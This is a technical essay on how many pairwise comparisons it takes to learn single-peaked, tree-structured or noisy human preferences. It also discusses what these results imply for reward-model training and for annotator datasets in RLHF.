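Suppose one person is at −0.1 and hasn't yet answered about the first pair of alternatives, while everybody else is at −1 and prefers the left one. If the alternatives are at −10 and 10, this person also prefers the left one, because it is 9.9 away and the right one is 10.1 away. If the left one is at −11 instead, this person prefers the right one, while the others still prefer the left. Nobody else's answers distinguish the two cases, so the questioner has to ask this person. The same argument applies to each of the m/2 pairs and each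 of the n people.

The lower bound of (n + 1)m/4 for the majority's ranking comes from the same construction, which has m/2 pairs of alternatives. To be sure which alternative in a pair the majority prefers, the questioner needs matching answers from more than half of the people, or (n + 1)/2 of them when n is odd. With 100 alternatives, unknown positions can require 50 queries per person for the individual rankings and about 25 for the majority's. These are worst cases, in which every pair is nearly a tie for everyone. People with widely spread positions would presumably need fewer queries.

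### When some people don't fit

Every method so far can give a wrong ranking, with no sign of the error, for a person whose preferences aren't single-peaked. To catch such errors, Conitzer has the questioner find the ranking as if the person's preferences were single-peaked, then ask the person to compare first place with second, second with third, and so on. If all m − 1 answers agree with the ranking, it is correct; otherwise, the questioner sorts the alternatives from scratch.

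If a fraction α of people don't fit a known axis, the average number of comparisons per person is O(m + αm log m), meaning at most a constant times m + αm log m when m is large. The first term covers the ranking and the check, which everyone goes through, and the second covers sorting for people who fail the check.

The ends-first procedure needs m − 1 queries. Its last query always compares the top two alternatives, so the check needs at most m − 2 new ones, for a total of 2m − 3. With 100 alternatives, that is 197 queries. If 10% of people then need sorting at about 525 queries each, the average is about 250 per person, less than half the number needed to sort for everyone. The procedure would save queries even if 60% of people didn't fit.

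On short lists, a much smaller share of people who don't fit the axis is enough to erase the saving. With nine alternatives, ranking and checking takes up to 15 queries and sorting takes up to 19, so the saving disappears once about a fifth of people don't fit. With four alternatives, both methods take up to five queries, so there is no saving even if everyone fits.

Checking also removes most of the benefit of knowing the alternatives' positions. With 100 alternatives, the midpoint search takes 13 queries, but the check takes up to 99 more. The total of up to 112 is still lower than 197, but it grows in proportion to the number of alternatives.

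If the axis is unknown, the questioner relies on an earlier person's ranking, and the check can fail if either person is a misfit. If misfits occur independently at rate α, the chance that at least one of the two is a misfit is 2α − α², or 19% when α is 10%. Conitzer recommends borrowing the previous person's ranking each time, because almost every check would fail if the questioner always used the first person's ranking and that person was a misfit. In practice, the questioner could keep one ranking for as long as it works. With 100 alternatives, each person needs about 300 queries for the ranking, 99 for the check and 19% of 525 for sorting. That is roughly 500 in total, compared with 525 for sorting everyone. A 10% misfit rate is therefore tolerable when the axis is known but removes nearly all of the saving when it is unknown.

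### One friend on the right

Conitzer's remedy suits a group in which most people fit the axis perfectly and a few don't fit at all. If everyone instead fits almost perfectly, even a small deviation can cause a large error.

Suppose eight election candidates are numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. A very left-wing voter ranks them in numerical order, except for moving candidate 5, a friend, up one place. The resulting ranking, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, is one swap away from single-peaked.

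The peak-first method first asks about the two middle candidates, 4 and 5. The voter prefers 5, so the questioner looks for the peak only on the right, and two more queries put it at 5. Working outwards from there gives the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, which puts the voter's real favourite fifth. The method gets nine of the 28 pairwise preferences wrong because one candidate, the voter's friend, is out of place. Three of the seven checking queries then fail, which reveals the mistake but doesn't show how to repair it.

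The ends-first procedure does better here. It compares candidate 1 with 8, then with 7, and so on, and returns the candidates in numerical order, getting only the pair 4 and 5 wrong. But it isn't safe in general. If the friend were candidate 8 and the voter ranked 8 first, followed by 1 to 7 in order, 8 would win every comparison and the procedure would reverse the voter's order of the other seven.

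Conitzer leaves open how to efficiently question people whose preferences are only roughly single-peaked. One crude option is to accept only single-peaked answers, even if some people then have to misreport their preferences. This prevents majority cycles in the reported preferences, and some might think it good for voters to have to ignore a candidate's charm. But anyone who wants to know what people actually prefer would get some wrong answers, with no sign of which ones.

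### How far is a group from single-peaked?

One small deviation can also leave a group without a common axis. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2017) gives an example in which many people rank four alternatives a, b, c, d and many others rank them d, c, b, a. Only the axis a, b, c, d and its mirror image fit both rankings. If one more person ranks them a, b, d, c, swapping the bottom two of the first ranking, no axis fits everyone.

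A yes-or-no test is therefore not very informative for a large group, and Erdélyi and colleagues compare several ways to measure how far a group's preferences are from single-peaked. In their main example, retold here with the five answer lengths, 100 of 202 readers rank the lengths from terse to exhaustive and another 100 rank them in reverse. One of the remaining two ranks them terse, short, medium, exhaustive, long, and the other ranks them exhaustive, long, medium, terse, short.

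| What we may change to make everyone fit | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| Remove people | 2 of 202 |
| Remove alternatives for everybody | 2 of 5 |
| Remove alternatives from individual rankings | 1 per person |
| Add axes, and let each person fit any one of them | 1 extra |
| Swap neighbours in rankings, counted over the whole group | 2 |
| Swap neighbours in rankings, counted per person | 1 |

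By the first measure, 99% of the group fits perfectly, but by the second, the group shares an axis for only three of the five lengths. The first measure should matter most to someone planning to question people, since it corresponds to Conitzer's α. The left-wing voter with a friend is only one swap away from fitting, yet the peak-first method still fails badly, so a small swap distance doesn't guarantee a small error.

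For most of these measures, finding the axis that gives the smallest distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Removing alternatives for everybody is an exception. If the axis is given, all of the measures are quick to compute.

Preferences that are nearly single-peaked don't guarantee a majority winner. Suppose 100 readers rank three lengths, from best to worst, as short, terse, medium. Another 100 rank them medium, short, terse, and one ranks them terse, medium, short. Swapping medium and short in the last reader's ranking would make the whole group single-peaked. Without that swap, the majority preferences form a cycle, because short beats terse by 200 to 1, terse beats medium by 101 to 100, and medium beats short by 101 to 100. The cycle arises only because the other 200 readers are exactly tied on two of the three pairs, so a single misfit would rarely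 matter this much in practice.

### From a line to a tree

If no line fits people's preferences, a tree might. Suppose a chatbot can give a plain answer or make it somewhat or very technical, somewhat or very funny, or somewhat or very brief. We can draw these answers as a tree with the plain answer in the centre and three branches, each running from the "somewhat" version to the "very" version. The very technical, very funny and very brief answers are at the tips of the branches. Answers at the tips are called leaves, and ℓ is the number of leaves, so here ℓ is 3.

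Preferences are single-peaked on a tree if each person has a favourite answer and likes other answers less the further they are from it along any branch. Three readers can then each rank a different answer last, which is impossible on a line. Dey and Misra note that a group with such preferences still always has an answer that no other answer beats by a strict majority.

When the tree is known, Dey and Misra's method cuts it into at most ℓ separate paths, finds the person's ranking of each path with the known-axis method, and merges the rankings two at a time. Each round of merging takes about m queries and halves the number of rankings left, so there are about log2 ℓ rounds. For n people the total is Θ(mn log ℓ), meaning it grows in proportion to mn log ℓ and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Dey and Misra prove this lower bound only for trees whose arms are equally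 long and meet at one centre.

A line has two leaves, so log2 ℓ is 1 and the total is proportional to mn, as before. A star is the other extreme, since every alternative except the central one is a leaf. A person whose favourite is the centre can rank the others in any order, so for large m a star saves almost nothing compared with sorting. The table shows how the shape matters for seven alternatives, using counts that follow directly from the definition.

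| Structure | Leaves (ℓ) | Possible rankings | Queries, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 64 | 6 |
| Three arms of two | 3 | 216 | 8 |
| Star | 6 | 1,440 | 11 |
| No structure | – | 5,040 | 13 |

Dey and Misra also consider trees that become a line once d alternatives are removed. They rank the alternatives on the line and the d removed ones separately, then merge the two rankings, which takes O(mn + nd log d) queries for n people and m alternatives. When d is small, inserting each removed alternative into the finished ranking by binary search takes even fewer queries. With 100 alternatives, five of them removed, ranking the line takes 94 queries and each insertion takes at most seven, for a total of at most 129 per person, compared with 99 if all 100 fitted the line.

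This also works when the strays don't fit in any tree, as long as the questioner knows which alternatives they are. For example, the questioner could easily set aside a badly written draft among replies that otherwise differ only in tone. The questioner couldn't do this with the left-wing voter's friend, because the questioner doesn't know about the friendship and another voter would have a different friend.

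## What do noisy answers do to the count?

The counts so far are for raters who always answer correctly. Real raters skim, misclick and change their minds, and they make most of their mistakes when two alternatives are almost equally good. The fastest way of finding a peak is prone to these mistakes because it compares neighbours on the axis, which are the hardest alternatives to tell apart, especially close to the peak.

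### A search that starts with a coin toss

Suppose a chatbot has sixteen length settings, numbered 0 to 15, and a setting's position on the axis is its number divided by 15. A reader's ideal is halfway between settings 8 and 9. The reader's reward from a setting is −10 times the squared distance between its position and the ideal. Settings 8 and 9 tie for best, at −0.01, and setting 0 is worst, at −3.2. The reader's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the chance of picking the better setting depends on the difference between the two settings' rewards.

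The search for the peak begins by comparing the two middle settings, 7 and 8. Setting 8 is better by only 0.09, so the reader picks it 52% of the time. A majority vote would need about 1,400 independent answers to be right 95% of the time. No single reader could supply them, because they would remember their earlier answers. Other readers' answers help only if their ideals are on the same side of 7.5.

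If the first answer is right, the search next compares 11 with 12, which the reader gets right 57% of the time, and then 9 with 10, where the figure is 52% again. The reader has a 15% chance of getting all three right. Picking a setting at random would find one of the two best 12.5% of the time, so the four queries that were enough with perfect answers are now hardly better than guessing.

### Asking about settings further apart

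In this example, the difference in reward between two settings is 20 times the distance between them times the distance from their midpoint to the ideal. So the questioner can make a question easier by choosing settings that are further apart but have the same midpoint. Settings 13 and 2 have the same midpoint as 8 and 7 but are 11 times as far apart. The reader picks 13 over 2 in 73% of answers, so a majority vote needs only about 11 answers to be right 95% of the time.

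Comparing 2 with 13 can replace comparing 7 with 8 only if the reader's preferences are symmetric about the peak. Suppose another reader has the same ideal but minds long answers more, so that above the ideal the reward is −40 times the squared distance from it. This reader prefers 2 to 13 85% of the time. A questioner who assumed symmetry would wrongly conclude that the ideal is below 7.5, and asking more people like this reader would only make the questioner more confident of it. Comparing 7 with 8 would still give the right answer more often than not, because both settings are below the ideal.

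The ends-first procedure repeatedly removes whichever end of the axis the reader likes less. It also starts with settings that are far apart, and it doesn't need symmetry. It is much more robust to noise than comparing neighbours. If a wrong answer removes the wrong end, the next comparison is more one-sided and tends to correct the imbalance.

The table gives each method's chance of ending at setting 8 or 9 for the first reader, calculated from the assumptions above.

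| Method | Answers used | Chance of finding a best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0 | 12.5% |
| Peak search, neighbours | 4 | 15% |
| Peak search, neighbours, each question asked five times | 20 | 18% |
| Peak search, distant pairs | 4 | 46% |
| Peak search, distant pairs, each question asked five times | 20 | 74% |
| Ends first | 15 | 61% |

Using distant pairs requires a second assumption, that people don't become less reliable when the alternatives are very different. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) uses an ideal-point model in which the chance of preferring one item is a logistic function of the difference between the two items' squared distances from the person's ideal point, multiplied by a noise constant. A higher constant means more reliable answers. The paper tries three versions of the constant. In the first,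 it is the same for every pair, as in the sixteen-setting example, and distant pairs are easier. In the second, it is inversely proportional to the distance between the items, so 13 against 2 is exactly as hard as 8 against 7. In the third, it falls exponentially with that distance, and the easiest pairs on an axis of length 1 are half the axis apart. It isn't obvious which version suits AI responses. A reader may well find a terse answer and an exhaustive one hard to compare because they are useful for different things.

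### What theory says about noisy search

The simplest theory of noisy binary search assumes that every answer has the same chance of being wrong. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, credit Burnashev and Zigangirov with an almost exact count for this case. The number of queries still grows with log2 m, but it is also inversely proportional to the information in each answer. A perfectly reliable answer carries one bit, one that is right 73% of the time carries about 0.15 bits, and one that is right 52% of the time carries about 0.0014 bits. For sixteen settings and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives an average of about 63 queries at 73% reliability and about 5,900 at 52%.

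Neighbour comparisons get harder towards the peak, so a fixed error rate doesn't describe them well. Gretta and Price study a more realistic version, in which the questioner has a row of coins with steadily increasing chances of heads and must find where the chance crosses 50%. Each coin represents a question about two neighbours, and heads means that the reader prefers the one on the left. Karp and Kleinberg showed earlier that finding a place where the chance is within ε of 50% takes a number of flips proportional to log m / ε².

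This target is easier to meet than finding the exact peak, but it can be too loose. With ε at 0.1, ten of the sixteen settings, from 4 to 13, would count as acceptable, even though the reader prefers 8 in 71% of comparisons with either 4 or 13. Accepting only settings 8 and 9 requires an ε of about 0.02, which takes 25 times as many answers.

Gretta and Price mainly improve the constants. Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms have the better formula, but Gretta and Price estimate that they are worse than simply repeating each question unless m exceeds about 10^(10^11). Their own method keeps a probability for each possible location of the crossing, asks about the median and updates the probabilities after each answer. In their experiments with ε at 0.1, this method beat repetition on rows of a thousand coins or more. With a billion coins, repetition used 2.3 times as many flips.

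Besides single-peaked preferences, these guarantees require comparisons between neighbouring settings to become steadily more one-sided further from the peak. This happens if the reward is concave, meaning that it falls more and more steeply away from the peak. A reader who finds everything above setting 12 almost equally useless may still have single-peaked preferences, but their choice between 14 and 15 is nearly random, even though both are far from the peak.

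Searching for an ideal point lets the questioner use distant pairs. Canal and colleagues treat each pair as a noisy cut through the space of possible ideals, halfway between the two items. Their main method picks cuts that have an even chance of going either way and that divide the space where the ideal is most uncertain. For two or more dimensions, they prove that it needs at most on the order of

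d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (ε k²)

answers, where d is the number of dimensions, ε measures the remaining uncertainty (roughly the squared error in position) and k is a floor on how decisive the pairs are. With constant noise, k grows in proportion to the distance between the items. Choosing pairs eleven times as far apart therefore makes the second term 121 times smaller, which is close to the reduction from 1,400 answers to 11 in the example. Canal and colleagues' lower bound contains only the first term, but they suspect that this is a weakness of their analysis, since noise should slow down any method.

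They also tested both of their methods on simulated users with a four-dimensional map of 10,000 foods, and both clearly beat random questions. Random questions beat an earlier method that chose its questions carefully but handled noise by repeating each one and taking a majority vote. The methods differed in how they estimated the ideal as well as in how they chose questions, but the result suggests that a questioner with a good model of the noise should ask many different questions and combine the answers statistically.

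Without symmetry, the questioner can use "dueling convex optimization", which finds the highest point of a concave reward function (or the lowest point of a convex loss) from noisy comparisons. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) gives a method that uses the answers to estimate which direction is uphill, then steps that way. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ answers to get within ε of the best reward if the reward is smooth and concave. If the reward also curves at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, 1/ε² answers are enough. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) proves that no method can improve on 1/ε² in general, even with that curvature. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) shows that about d/ε queries are enough for a smooth function in d dimensions if every answer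 correctly identifies the better point.

In the sixteen-setting example, the loss of reward is proportional to the squared error in position. At the rates above, cutting that loss to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many answers if the questioner knows that preferences are symmetric and uses distant pairs, but it can take a hundred times as many if the questioner knows only that the reward is smooth and sharply curved.

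Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, extend the theory to losses that can change after every question. They add up the loss from both alternatives shown and compare the total with that of the best fixed choice. For smooth, sharply curved losses, the excess grows roughly as the square root of the number of questions. The average excess per question therefore falls at the same rate as for a loss that stays fixed.

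### How reliable are human raters?

The best evidence on how consistently individuals answer comes from asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

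Repeat agreement is lower than accuracy because either answer can be wrong. If each answer is independently right 80% of the time, two answers agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. By the same calculation, 59% agreement corresponds to about 71% accuracy. That is far higher than the 52% for neighbouring settings in the example, but the researchers deliberately chose pairs with substantial differences. People would presumably answer less consistently when comparing two responses next to each other on an axis. The sample is also very small, with 29 "slightly better" cases.

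There are more figures for agreement between different people, but these mix mistakes with differences in taste. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of comparisons, 56% of the time. The dataset's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals comparing work from their own occupation agreed 71% of the time, even though each comparison took them over an hour on average. Agreement was close to 80% in *TaP* (2025) and around 80% in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where annotators of legal answers followed a detailed rubric.

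In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people and AI models relabel human-verified comparisons, and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones. They separated objective comparisons, such as those that depend on a fact, from subjective ones.

| Who labelled the comparisons again | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
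| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI models with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The figures for people are probably too high for a search near a peak. Liu and colleagues' annotators discarded comparisons they couldn't decide, such as those where a user asked something vague and both responses were requests for clarification in slightly different words. Neighbours on an axis will often be about that similar.

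Published datasets can also be less noisy than the answers they were built from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which keeps many judgements per comparison to study disagreement, found that people often disagree about which of two responses to an open-ended prompt is better.

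### Errors that don't average out

Asking more questions removes random errors but not errors that lean the same way each time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters' errors are of the second kind. They compared scores that the same person had given to almost the same thing on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 36% did, although the matched prompts were less similar. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

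A score of 10 followed by 100 for the same greeting looks like random noise, and Ghafouri and colleagues classify it as a case where the person had no real preference. Other errors seem to depend on wording. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters also gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

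Part of that link could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also concerns scores, which may be less stable than choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but an efficient search soon reaches pairs where neither is.

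Wu tested how errors on close comparisons affect reward models. Reversing a random 16% to 33% of labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The test on close comparisons is harsher than real noise because Wu reversed every close label, while a real rater still gets about half of them right.

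Better instructions might reduce the noise. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple game (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025). Training them to judge by a particular rule made their answers fit it more closely, and in some cases so did rewording the question. The training didn't always carry over to a new task, which the researchers think may be because it tired people out.

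## Does reward-model training pose the problem that these results solve?

Reward-model training mostly doesn't pose this problem. The comparison counts so far assume a questioner who asks one person at a time about a fixed list of alternatives. Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare elections with reward modelling in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, and the differences they find also apply to learning single-peaked rankings.

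| | Learning a single-peaked ranking | Training a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed list | New responses to every prompt |
| People | One identified person at a time | A pool of annotators, each of whom sees a small part of the data |
| Questions | Each depends on earlier answers | Developers usually choose the pairs in advance |
| Result | A ranking of the list, or its top item | A score for any response, including ones nobody has compared |

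Even the number of alternatives, m, is unclear in reward modelling. Dai and Fleisig treat each combination of a prompt and a response as one alternative, because a reward model has to score every such combination. On that view, m is practically infinite, but annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. If the alternatives are the responses an annotator sees side by side, m is usually two.

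Conitzer, who devised the single-peaked algorithms, considers other possibilities with Freedman and colleagues in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). These include probability distributions over responses and every possible setting of a model's parameters, which the paper calls conceptually intractable. The choice matters because the saving from single-peakedness grows with m and is zero when m is two.

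### What annotators see

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* is a typical recent dataset. Each of its 40,476 entries contains a conversation and two responses to it, written by different models from a pool of 17. Annotators pick one of six verdicts, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and cannot choose a tie. *RightDiff* (2026) trains on about 109,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, Skywork Reward Preference 80K and two other public sources.

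Other datasets differ in size but not much in form. The dataset in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contains 821 judgements from 87 people, who also saw two responses side by side but could rate them as about the same. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to test a training method, has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, and four people judged each pair. In all of these datasets, people compare two responses at a time (m is two), so knowing the axis saves nothing within a single comparison.

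Some datasets have more than two responses per prompt but don't rank them all. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 pairs built from 2,243 prompts. Nearly every prompt has one accepted response, usually written by an expert, and two or three rejected ones that aren't ranked against each other.

Ranked slates, in which an annotator orders several responses to one prompt, are closer to the problem that Conitzer's algorithms solve. The best-known example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, for which annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that the developers then split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses became 36 comparisons. They add that most alignment methods still work on pairs, and that many academic studies score several responses with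 a reward model and keep only the best and the worst.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a Meta dataset whose annotators choose the best of four responses. Each choice reveals the annotator's preference in three of the six possible pairs. If the annotator's preferences were single-peaked on a known axis, choosing a response at either end of the axis would reveal all six, and choosing one of the middle two would reveal four. The extra preferences would require no more questions, but they could be inferred only if the four responses really lay along a line.

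### Who answers, and when

Conitzer's algorithms choose each question using the same person's earlier answers, so they can't be used unless someone records who gave each answer. HH-RLHF, a dataset of 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, doesn't link choices to people. Zhang and colleagues compare it with PRISM and Community Alignment, which both record who made each choice. The median annotator made 19 choices in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment.

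In principle, 67 comparisons are four more than needed to rank 64 alternatives on a known axis. But the 67 choices in Community Alignment concern different sets of four responses, spread over about 26 conversations, so together they don't rank any set of alternatives. Different people also rarely judge the same set. Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first general preference dataset in which several people answer the same prompts, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

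Timing is a smaller obstacle. If a contract delivers comparisons in six weekly batches, the developer can ask each annotator six rounds of questions. Six rounds are enough to find an annotator's peak among 64 alternatives, but the ends-first procedure could rank only seven alternatives in that time. A labelling program could instead choose the next pair as soon as an annotator answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) already selects pairs by how informative they are likely to be, although it uses a language model to judge them, which keeps the experiments cheap and repeatable.

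### Scoring responses that nobody has compared

Dai and Fleisig divide reward modelling into two tasks: combining people's conflicting preferences, and extending them to new text. They think RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on the second. The query-complexity results don't address that task, because a person's ranking of nine responses to one prompt is little help by itself in predicting how they would judge a tenth response or responses to another prompt.

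A reward model can also fail to reproduce annotators' preferences when the developer knows every annotator's preference on every pair. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that shows this for a simple kind of reward model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In some cases, everyone prefers one response to another, but the fitted model gives the other a higher score. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the pairs, and the pairs with the most influence on the fit can pull the weights in the wrong direction for the pair on which everyone agrees.

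The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, and large reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum. Still, better questions couldn't prevent this kind of failure, because it occurs even when every possible question has been answered.

### Three meanings of "one-dimensional"

A reward model gives each response a single number, so its treatment of preferences could be called "one-dimensional", but people can use that term for three quite different assumptions.

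- **A shared quality score.** Everyone would rank the responses the same way if they made no mistakes.
- **A shared axis with personal peaks.** Everyone agrees which responses are longer, say, but each reader has their own ideal length.
- **A shared trait that divides people.** Everyone agrees which responses contain more jokes. Some readers always want more and others always want fewer.

The table shows how many different rankings of nine responses one person could have under each assumption, when the questioner knows the axis. Here q is a response's quality, t is its position on the axis, p is the person's ideal position, and w is how much the person likes the trait (negative if they dislike it).

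| Assumption | Person's reward for a response | Possible rankings | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quality score | q | 1 | 0 |
| Personal peaks, only the order matters | Anything that falls on both sides of a peak | 256 | 8 |
| Personal peaks, ranking by distance | −(t − p)² | 37 | 6 |
| Divisive trait | w × t | 2 | 1 |

Bradley–Terry training assumes a shared quality score, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as a ground-truth reward function. If everyone shares that score, their preferences are trivially single-peaked on the axis from the worst response to the best. But that axis is the ranking itself, and a developer who doesn't already know it has to sort the responses to find it, so assuming single-peakedness saves no comparisons.

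Giving each person their own peak requires a different model. *PAL* (2024) contrasts Bradley–Terry with the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used ideal-point models to describe people who disagree. PAL learns a shared space and then places individuals or groups in it. But that space may have many dimensions, and preferences are single-peaked along a line only if the space has one dimension.

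A divisive trait also gives everyone single-peaked preferences, with all the peaks at the two ends of the axis. This case is the one-dimensional version of the annotator model that Dai and Fleisig propose, in which each person has their own weights for a response's features. Low-rank reward models apply the same idea to a few shared reward functions.

Comparison data often can't show which assumption is true. An even split between two responses may mean that people are guessing between equally good ones, that their ideals lie on opposite sides of the midpoint, or that half like a trait the other half dislikes. Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly and strongly divided. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population.

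The choice of responses can also hide people's peaks. Suppose one reader's ideal length is 50 words and another's is 150, but the chatbot only offers responses of 300, 400 and 500 words. Both readers rank the three from shortest to longest, just as they would if they both thought shorter was always better.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with values. They drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models. On average, only 15% of a model's sets included a response expressing traditional rather than secular values. Asking a model to write all four responses at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%.

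A dataset can even mix different standards of quality. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that annotators judged some HH-RLHF comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might win on helpfulness but lose on harmlessness, and the reward model is trained on the combined data without labels showing which criterion applied.

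### Why pairs chosen at random waste the structure

Suppose people do have ideal points and the developer knows where every response lies in the relevant space. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows how many comparisons it then takes to learn one person's ranking. That number depends on the number of dimensions, d, and above all on whether the questioner can choose each comparison based on earlier answers.

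As in Conitzer's midpoint search, each comparison shows which side of the boundary halfway between two options the person's ideal is on. The boundary is a point if d is 1, a line if d is 2 and a plane if d is 3. The boundaries for all the pairs cut the space into regions, and everyone in the same region has the same ranking. For a fixed d, the number of regions grows in proportion to m^(2d), far more slowly than m!, and finding a person's region takes at least about 2d log2 m comparisons.

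Jamieson and Nowak's method comes close to this. It takes the alternatives in random order and compares each new one with those before it, skipping any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. The region that could contain the ideal soon becomes small, so few new boundaries cross it. Once k alternatives are in place, the chance that the answer to a given comparison can't be inferred is proportional to 1/k². There are k possible comparisons for the new alternative, so the expected number of questions about it is proportional to 1/k, and the expected total for all m alternatives is proportional to log m.

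If every possible ranking is equally likely, the average number of queries is at most a constant times d log m. In simulations with 100 random points and up to 100 dimensions, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum. In the worst case it needs far more, since some arrangements require at least m − 1 queries even in two dimensions.

If the questioner picks pairs at random instead, learning the exact ranking takes almost all of them. Each pair of alternatives has a midpoint on the line, and a person's ranking depends on which two neighbouring midpoints they are between, so the sample has to include the two pairs with those midpoints. With 100 alternatives there are 4,950 pairs, and a random half of them includes both required pairs only about a quarter of the time. An adaptive questioner can learn the same ranking with at most 13 comparisons.

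This is a serious problem for anyone who wants exact individual rankings from existing datasets, but a reward model doesn't need exact rankings. On the same line with 100 alternatives, 67 random comparisons with perfect answers would leave about 3% of the pairs undecided on average. So random pairs are a poor way to recover someone's exact ranking, but they can still locate the person's ideal fairly well if the alternatives' positions are known and the answers are reliable.

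The number of dimensions matters more when there are few responses to rank. The following counts come from applying Jamieson and Nowak's formula to nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked at once.

| Dimensions | Possible rankings | Queries, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 6 |
| 2 | 583 | 10 |
| 3 | 5,119 | 13 |
| 5 | 94,852 | 17 |
| 8 or more | 362,880 (all of them) | 19 |

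In eight dimensions, nine responses in general position can be ranked in any order, so the assumption saves no comparisons. With four responses, two dimensions are enough to remove the saving, because finding the right one of the 18 possible rankings can take five comparisons, as many as sorting without the assumption. For slates of this size, the saving therefore depends on how many dimensions people's preferences over AI responses have.

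Jamieson and Nowak also tested an error-tolerant version of their method on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. A person tends to repeat the same mistake when asked again, so this version checks a doubtful comparison of two signals by comparing each with other signals and taking a vote. With a two-dimensional map, it used 14.5% of all the pairs and got 31% of the pairwise orders wrong. Most of that error came from the map, which contradicted 23% of the judgements even when the researchers used all of them. Adding a third dimension reduced the two error rates only slightly, to 29% and 21%. A low-dimensional map can therefore greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed and still misrepresent many preferences.

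### Why knowing the peaks isn't enough

Asking only for each person's peak saves the most comparisons, and those peaks are enough to find the Condorcet winner. Standard reward-model training instead ranks responses by Borda score, which also depends on how people rank the responses below their peak.

The fitted scores rank responses in the same order as Borda scores because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If the prediction were too low, raising the response's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must end up with the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for RLHF under the same idealised conditions, with every pair equally likely to be compared.

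Suppose three responses lie on an axis in the order a, b, c. Three people rank them a, b, c from best to worst, and two others rank b first. The table shows the Borda scores for the two single-peaked rankings that these two could have.

| Ranking of the other two people | a | b | c | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 60% | 70% | 20% | b |
| b, a, c | 80% | 70% | 0% | a |

The peaks are the same in both rows, and a is the Condorcet winner in both, since three of the five people like it best. But the reward model scores b above a in the first row and a above b in the second. In the first row, the fitted scores give b a 58% chance of beating a, although only 40% of the people prefer b to a. A developer who had asked only for people's favourites couldn't tell which row described them, so they couldn't work out what the standard method would have learned.

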